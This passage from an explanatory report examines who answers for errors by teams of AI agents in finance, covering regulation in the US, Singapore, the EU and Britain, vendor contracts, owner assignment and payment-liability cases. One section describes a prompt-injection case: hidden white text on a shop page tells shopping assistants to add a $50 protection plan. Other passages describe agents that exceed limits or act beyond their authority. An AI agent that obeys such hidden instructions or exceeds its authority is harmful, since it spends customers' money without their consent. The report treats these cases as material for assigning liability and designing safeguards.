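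Even for covered models, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC expects it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under a footnote that appears in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, banks are to use their own risk management to decide the controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. Supervisors can still criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law, according to KPMG (2026).

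The exclusion will become more awkward as banks give agents more important work. The law firm Goodwin (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that banks may consider using agentic AI "for material financial decisions". The agencies said in April that they planned a request for information about banks' use of AI, and The Financial Express still described it as a plan in June. Such a request only collects views, so binding rules would take longer.

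Brokers have firmer duties. FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC, stated in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to write supervisory procedures and to give a qualified person responsibility for each type of business. The SEC rule that Knight Capital broke also requires the chief executive of a firm with direct market access to certify its risk controls every year.

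In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that tasks with many steps can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do and where to involve a person, but these suggestions don't cover who is accountable when one agent misleads another.

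### Singapore

Singapore's guidelines have the broadest scope. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, lists AI agents among the forms covered. MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities", as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

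Firms should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on controls throughout a system's life by 7 October 2028. Tan adds that MAS will consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents, so MAS will probably add to the current text.

The draft proposed that each firm keep an accurate inventory of all its AI use, which raises the question of how to count agents. The trade association ASIFMA (2026) responded that it was unclear whether several agents on one underlying system need separate entries, and warned that the inventory could become unmanageable. It also thought the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning.

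A single inventory entry for the invoice team wouldn't show that only one of its agents can send money, but if every running copy had its own entry, the list would change by the minute. A workable compromise is one entry for the team and one for each role in it, such as "paying agent", with the individual copies identified in the logs.

MAS has also worked with firms on more technical guidance. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes SAFR, an industry framework that covers how firms authorise an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the system records. Because SAFR is an industry proposal, a firm can use it as a checklist but not as proof of compliance.

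### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. Teams of agents that pay invoices, trade shares or assess loans to companies are not on this list.

A high-risk system must record events automatically. The firm that uses it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The firm must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them override or stop it and must take account of automation bias. Review by a clerk who has two minutes and no way to stop a decision would therefore be poor evidence of compliance.

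The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, gives firms more time than they expected before the high-risk duties start. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the trade association Leaseurope, it moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Credit scoring usually belongs to this group. For systems built into products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

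The Act as adopted in 2024 does not mention AI agents, so it doesn't specify whether a team of them counts as one system or several. A bank that uses a team of agents for consumer loans would be wise to treat it as one system. If the bank documents each agent separately, every agent may have a complete file while nobody has described or logged what passes between them.

The EU's operational-resilience rules, known as DORA, have applied since January 2025 and cover far more systems, including the invoice team if a bank or insurer runs it. They make the management body ultimately responsible for managing IT risk. Firms must record IT incidents, report major ones and keep a register of their IT service contracts. The rules cover agents because agents are software, but they have no provisions for failures that arise between agents.

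### What a contract can and cannot move

A bank often rents an agent from a software vendor, which in turn rents the model from its maker. Each controls something different:

| Party | What it usually controls | What the bank should ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model maker | The model and its versions | Fixed versions and notice before a change |
| Software vendor | The agent's prompts, tools and harness | Full logs, test results and help after a loss |
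| Bank | How it joins the agents, and their permissions and limits | n/a |

A contract can set who pays, but it doesn't release the bank from its duties to its regulator. In Singapore, firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, as CNA reports in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Under DORA, a financial firm likewise remains fully responsible when it buys IT services, and the American agencies took the same position in their 2023 guidance on third parties.

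Banks have argued for a narrower duty. ASIFMA wanted the Singapore guidelines to concentrate on AI that a firm buys directly, and to leave out AI that suppliers use in their own operations. This is reasonable, since a bank can hardly inspect every tool its law firm or cleaning company uses. But the distinction is hard to apply to outsourced work. If a payments company uses agents to process a bank's transfers, the bank has bought a service rather than an AI system, yet an error by those agents can still cost its customers money.

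The money a bank can recover is usually limited too, because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose the invoice firm rents its reading agent for 24,000 euros a year under such a cap, and the Danish supplier goes bankrupt before it returns the overpaid 41,570 euros. Even if the vendor accepts all the blame, the firm loses 17,570 euros. If the same fault causes ten such losses in a year, the firm bears 391,700 of the 415,700 euros lost.

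The vendor has the same problem with the model maker. If it paid the model maker 3,000 euros for this agent's calls and their contract has a similar cap, it can recover at most 3,000 of its 24,000 euros. The firm usually has no contract with the model maker, so it can't bring a contract claim against it.

Hand-offs between two vendors' agents are even harder to cover, because each vendor's contract may define the decisive error as the other agent's. After the 48,000-euro payment, the reader agent's vendor could then blame the checker agent, the checker agent's vendor could blame the reader agent, and neither would pay under its own contract. The firm can prevent this by having both vendors sign the same rule, such as an equal split of the loss from any error that passes from one agent to the other.

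Contracts also determine what evidence the firm will have. The AI Act requires the firm to keep only the logs under its control, so logs that stay on a vendor's servers may be gone when the firm needs them. The contract should give the firm its own copy of them, including each agent's inputs.

Insurance may not fill the remaining gap. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 while standard policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth figure is a poor measure of the size of the risk, because there were probably very few lawsuits in 2021. The gaps in cover are a better reason for a firm to ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a mistaken payment by an agent.

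The law firm Linklaters reports that Britain's Treasury Committee also wants the government to bring the largest AI and cloud providers under direct supervision as critical third parties. That would give regulators power over companies that a single bank can't easily influence. The bank would still answer for how it uses their models.

### Assigning owners before launch

None of these rules tells a firm who should own a hand-off between two agents. The firm has to decide that itself, and it is easiest to do before launch, when nobody yet has a loss to explain. A workable procedure has seven steps:

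1. List every agent, every hand-off that appears in the test traces and every shared resource, such as a supplier file or a spending limit.
2. Name one person for each agent, who answers for its instructions, permissions and version.
3. Give each hand-off to the owner of the receiving agent, who knows best what that agent needs. This owner can block the launch if something is missing.
4. Name one person for the whole team, who answers for the final result, the joint tests and the limits.
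5. Check that each owner has enough information and time, and the authority to stop the agents. If not, give the job to someone more senior.
6. Identify the senior manager whose responsibilities include the team's work, and have that manager sign the launch decision.
7. Record what each owner saw before signing, including known weaknesses. Repeat the affected steps when an agent changes or an owner leaves.

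A firm needs an owner for the whole team of agents because otherwise every part can have an owner while nobody answers for the payment. The owner of the paying agent could correctly say that the agent did what it should with an approved record.

Each agent, each connection and the team as a whole needs an owner, so the number of assignments grows with the number of connections. Four agents in a fixed sequence have three hand-offs and need eight assignments. Seven agents in a sequence need 14. If all seven can message one another, they form 21 pairs and need 29. A firm that can't find sensible owners for all 29 has a good reason to remove some connections.

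If an orchestrator launches temporary sub-agents, the firm can name a responsible person for each type of sub-agent, since it can't name one for each individual sub-agent in advance. It can then block the orchestrator from launching any type that has no responsible person.

For the invoice team, five people can cover the eight assignments:

| Owner | Agent | Incoming hand-off | Has to answer for |
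| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document systems lead | Reader | n/a | Whether the record matches the invoice |
| Supplier data manager | Matching agent | From the reader | Whether a missing fact stops the work |
| Payables controller | Checking agent | From the matching agent | What a pass has to prove |
| Treasury operations manager | Paying agent | From the checking agent | Payment limits, the bank key and duplicate transfers |
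| Head of finance operations | Whole team | n/a | Joint tests, the launch and stopping the team |

The supplier file is a shared resource, and the supplier data manager would own it too.

After the payment of 48,000 euros, the head of finance operations has to explain the whole loss. The supplier data manager has to explain why the hand-off from the reader had no currency field. The payables controller has to explain why a record could pass without being compared with the invoice, and the treasury operations manager why a payment far above the supplier's usual amount needed no approval. None of these people is at fault merely because their name is in the table.

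Fault depends on what each person knew and did. Suppose the head of finance operations approved the launch based on a report of 300 clean trials, only 15 of which used foreign currencies. If the report included that figure and nobody asked to test more foreign invoices, the head of finance operations should answer for launching too early. If the testers left it out, they have more to answer for. If the payables controller had asked in writing for a currency check and the senior manager refused to delay the launch, the senior manager bears most of the responsibility.

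The firm can test the assignments before it relies on them. It gives the five owners a hypothetical loss, such as a duplicate payment after a late confirmation from the bank. Each owner then writes down separately who would have to answer for it. If they write different names, the table isn't clear enough.

The same table can include agents that the firm doesn't run. If the Danish supplier starts to answer billing queries with its own agent, the firm can't appoint an owner for that agent, but it can make the supplier data manager responsible for what the manager's team accepts from the agent. Without that entry, a false answer about a bank account could enter the supplier file through a hand-off that nobody at the firm is responsible for.

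## Settling who bears the loss when a customer's agent pays

A firm can decide in advance which manager is responsible for each of its own agents. But when a customer's agent pays a shop, the customer, the agent's maker, the shop and the bank each control only part of the transaction, and none of them can assign responsibility to the others. Banks have already detected personal agents at work in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In a survey by the vendor Darwinium, 55% of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders reported legitimate agent activity linked to actions on customers' accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026).

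### One payment and three agents

Suppose a customer tells the agent on her phone to buy six garden chairs for up to $900. Her agent finds a shop whose sales agent offers chairs at $140 each, accepts the offer and pays $840. A third agent, at her bank, checks the payment for fraud.

| Party | What it knows | What it can't see | Error it could stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | What she wants and why | The shop's offer, unless her agent shows it to her | An unclear request |
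| Her agent | The request, the limit and the shop's description | Whether the description is true | A misreading or an overspend |
| Shop's agent | The stock, the real chairs and the terms of sale | The original request and the limit | A false or unclear description |
| Bank's agent | Her usual spending, the shop's account and the amount | The chairs and the request | A payment to a suspected fraudster |

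If the chairs turn out to be indoor ones, the bank's agent could not have caught the mistake, because $840 to a furniture shop is an ordinary payment. The customer could have caught it only if her agent had shown her the order before paying.

Agents also make it harder for banks to detect fraud. Fraud checks often treat signs of automation, such as unusually fast clicks, as evidence of a thief in the account, and legitimate agents produce the same signs. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes two open questions for banks: how to confirm that an agent has permission to act, and who bears the loss when it makes a mistake. Payment schemes for agents mostly address the first question.

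### How payment schemes record permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, records the customer's permission in mandates, which are digital records that she signs with a secret key on her device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

If the customer is present, the purchase works like this:

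1. The shop signs a cart that lists the items and the price.
2. The customer looks at the cart on her device and signs it too, which creates a cart mandate.
3. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

If a customer wants her agent to buy something later, when she isn't present, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. It contains the agent's restatement of her request, along with conditions such as which shops the agent may use, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the permission expires. In the code Google first published, these conditions had their own fields, but a price limit had to go in the free-text description. Ordinary software can't reliably enforce a limit written in free text. Anyone adopting a newer version should check that the amount and currency have their own fields.

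The card networks have focused on identifying the agent. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, an approved agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. If the token also carries a $900 limit, software can reject a larger payment. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its messages to the shop's website so the shop can check that the agent is approved. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* argues that banks need similar "know your agent" checks alongside their existing customer checks.

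### What a signed mandate proves

A valid cart mandate is good evidence that someone with the customer's key approved the listed items at the listed price, and that the shop offered them. It doesn't prove that the customer read the cart, that the customer was the one holding the phone, or that the goods match their description.

An intent mandate proves less, because the customer signs the agent's version of her request before anyone has chosen a product. If she asks for garden chairs and the agent writes "six chairs, up to $900", her signature makes the agent's omission of "garden" look like her decision. The checking agent in the invoice team created the same problem when it approved a record that was already missing its currency. A scheme could reduce this risk by storing the customer's original words next to the agent's restatement.

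Mandates are more useful for finding where an error began. If the original request includes "garden" and the intent mandate doesn't, the customer's agent dropped the word. If the cart lists garden chairs and the parcel contains indoor ones, the shop is at fault. An agent's identity is even weaker evidence, since an approved agent can misread a request as easily as any other.

### What the banks' terms say

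Several American banks have told customers that customers must bear the losses their agents cause. In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that warns against using outside agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, the bank treats everything the agent does as "authorized by You". It treats the actions of anyone who obtains the login after the agent leaks it the same way. Citi also accepts no duty to check whether an action conflicts with the customer's instructions.

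The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning that week. A version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* that does not mention AI already made customers responsible for payments by anyone they shared their login with, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization".

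| Bank | Position on an outside agent's actions |
| --- | --- |
| Citi | The customer authorised them, including what others do with a leaked login |
| PNC | The bank isn't responsible for them |
| Citizens | The customer is responsible for everything the agent does |
| Wells Fargo | The customer authorised them, even if unwanted or unintended |
| Truist | The bank may treat them as authorised until the customer revokes access |

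The Wells Fargo terms took effect on 24 November, and PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported the change that day. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, which takes effect on 14 January 2027, is more cautious. It makes the customer's responsibility "subject to applicable law" and lets the customer end that responsibility by changing the login or telling the bank. Truist will allow agents only through connections it has approved, and it has not approved any yet.

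Citi told reporters that it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their login. The concern is reasonable because a bank can't inspect an outside agent or easily tell it apart from a thief. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that in October, JPMorgan cited the danger of thousands of "rogue agents", and Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account.

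The banks also have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which estimates that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents pushed the banks into paying 3% on that money, the interest would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Citi's section on agents exempts those that Citi provides. This may be fair, since Citi can test its own agents, but it also gives customers a reason to avoid competitors' agents.

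Regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions on access, according to Albu, but they seem less comfortable with the liability terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking at whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining the question. The two reactions are compatible because blocking an agent prevents a loss, while the liability terms only decide who pays when one occurs.

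### When an agent's payment counts as authorised in the US

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers' bank accounts and debit cards. Credit cards have separate rules. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer gained nothing from it. If the customer reports a stolen login within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. The cap rises to $500 if she reports it later, and she can lose more if she waits over 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer.

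An important exception applies when a customer gives someone her card or login. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, she is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. In an example from the software vendor Backbase, someone given a card to buy a sandwich buys a Tesla instead, and the bank doesn't have to refund the purchase.

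It is unclear how this applies to software. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or it could treat the agent's maker as the person she gave the login to. In either case, she would probably be liable if the agent misread her request or spent too much.

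Suppose instead that a thief steals the customer's login from the agent's maker and takes $5,000. She never gave the thief the login, so the transfer appears to meet the definition of unauthorised. She would lose $50 under Regulation E if she reported it promptly, but $5,000 under Citi's terms.

Citi's position looks weak here because the Act bars agreements that waive a customer's rights and requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. Showing that the customer ignored a warning may not help the bank, since under the commentary even writing a PIN on a debit card doesn't raise a customer's liability. Citi's agreement makes an exception for applicable law in the sentence about agents' errors, where the law probably favours the bank anyway, but not in the sentence about leaked logins. According to 송, no court or regulator appears to have tested the commentary on an AI agent, so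 all of this remains a prediction.

Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Under the rules for business transfers in most states, a bank can leave the loss with the customer if it acted in good faith and followed an agreed security procedure that was commercially reasonable. Under Citi's agreement, customers already accept that its procedures are commercially reasonable. An American firm whose AI agent makes payments should therefore assume that it has little protection beyond what it negotiates.

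### How British and EU law differs

In Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If a customer denies consenting, the bank has to show that she did, and a record that someone used her login isn't necessarily enough. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though it can deduct up to £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. The customer bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent, and a bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent counts as gross negligence.

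For most online payments, the customer has to confirm the transaction in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation must be tied to the amount and the payee. An agent with only a password therefore usually can't complete the payment. A company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts needs a licence and has to hold insurance or a similar guarantee. If such a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and the licensed company, which may be the agent's maker, has to repay the bank if it was responsible.

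| Event | US law on consumer accounts | British and EU law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent misreads the request | Probably authorised | Authorised if the customer confirmed the payment |
| Agent exceeds its limit | Probably authorised until she tells the bank to stop | Unclear if she only gave permission in advance |
| Thief uses a leaked login | Probably unauthorised | Unauthorised, but gross negligence may shift the loss |
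| Fraudster deceives the agent into paying | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, though a British refund scheme may apply |

The British scheme requires banks to refund victims of many bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. It doesn't cover card payments or ordinary disputes with a genuine shop. Because it was designed for people who are deceived, it is unclear whether it covers a payment made by a customer's AI agent that was tricked.

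### Choosing who should pay

The law on authorised payments mainly divides losses between customers and banks. It covers the agent's maker, which may have caused the error, in much less detail. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The ability to absorb the loss also matters, since a customer may lose a month's rent while a company can spread the same amount over many sales.

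Suppose an agent's maker handles a million purchases a month, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each error costs $60 to put right. The errors then cost $60,000 a month, or six cents per purchase. A better check would halve the errors for $20,000 a month. If the maker bears the losses, the check saves it $30,000, for a net gain of $10,000. If customers bear them, the maker spends $20,000 and gains nothing except perhaps a better reputation. Customers can't easily press for the check, because they don't know the error rate.

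### The agent misreads the request

Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy garden chairs, and it buys indoor ones for $840. If the agent showed her a cart clearly labelled "indoor chairs" and she approved it, she should bear the loss, because she could have prevented the mistake in a few seconds. If the agent bought the chairs without asking, or showed her only a price and an "approve" button, the agent's maker should pay, because it designed the screen and can test the agent on thousands of requests.

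There is a case for making the shop bear the loss only if its description was unclear, and almost no case for making the bank bear it, since the bank knew nothing about the chairs. If the customer can return the goods, the loss may be no more than the return postage. Customers in Britain and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, while American customers depend mostly on the shop's own policy.

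### A merchant's text deceives the agent

Now suppose the shop's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for assistants to add a $50 protection plan. The total is $890, which is within the limit, and the customer can't see the text. The shop should bear this loss because it could have prevented it by not writing the instruction. The maker of the customer's agent should be next to bear it, because it knows that web pages can contain such text and can stop its agent from treating a product page as a source of instructions.

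A harder case is a fake shop that takes $840 and disappears. The customer's bank may have seen complaints about the shop's account, and the bank or payment processor that accepted the shop as a client had a chance to check it. Card disputes already put some of the loss on the party that could have checked, since the shop's processor usually has to cover a refund that the shop can't pay. For bank transfers, splitting the loss between the agent's maker and the two banks would give all three a reason to improve their safeguards. Leaving the loss with the customer makes sense only if she ignored a specific warning about the shop.

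### The agent exceeds its limit

Suppose a customer sets a $900 limit and her agent buys six chairs at $190 each, for a total of $1,140, which is $240 over. The loss should go to the party that knew the limit and could have enforced it. If the limit existed only in the customer's conversation with her agent, that party is the agent's maker. The bank and the shop can both fairly object that nobody told them about the limit.

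The answer changes if the limit was part of the payment. A bank or network that receives a token with a $900 limit and lets $1,140 through should refund the excess, because it failed to make a simple comparison. If the shop received a mandate showing the limit and charged more anyway, the shop should refund the excess.

If the customer keeps the chairs, she should still pay the $900 she was willing to spend, so only the $240 overspend is in dispute. Her claim to that money is weaker if she gave the agent her full bank login when a limited token was available, and weaker still if she saw an earlier overspend and did nothing.

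### Two agents agree on terms neither side wanted

In the last case, the agents negotiate. The shop's agent offers to lower the price from $840 to $780 if the customer gives up her right to return the chairs. Her agent accepts on the condition that the shop replace any broken chair free for five years, and the shop's agent agrees. The chairs are too wide for her terrace, and she would have paid the extra $60 to keep the right to return them. The shop's owner would rather have accepted returns than promise five years of replacements. Both agents stayed within their limits, and the mandate is valid.

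The deal probably binds both sides in the United States. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Each side should arguably bear its own loss because it chose an agent and let it negotiate. This is reasonable between two companies, which can test their agents and restrict what they may offer. It is harsher on a consumer, who can do neither, so the shop should have to let her cancel before it ships the chairs.

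Each maker can argue that its agent worked as intended and that it couldn't control the other agent. That argument fails if one company supplied both agents, because it could have tested them against each other. The bank has the best defence, since it saw only an ordinary payment that was smaller than the original offer.

Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure as beyond any single organisation's controls, so a rule that binds both agents would help more than a rule about blame. British and EU law already has such a rule for this deal, because a consumer can't waive the 14-day right to cancel. A payment network could go further by requiring a separate signature from each side before its agent gives up a right or takes on an obligation that lasts longer than the sale.
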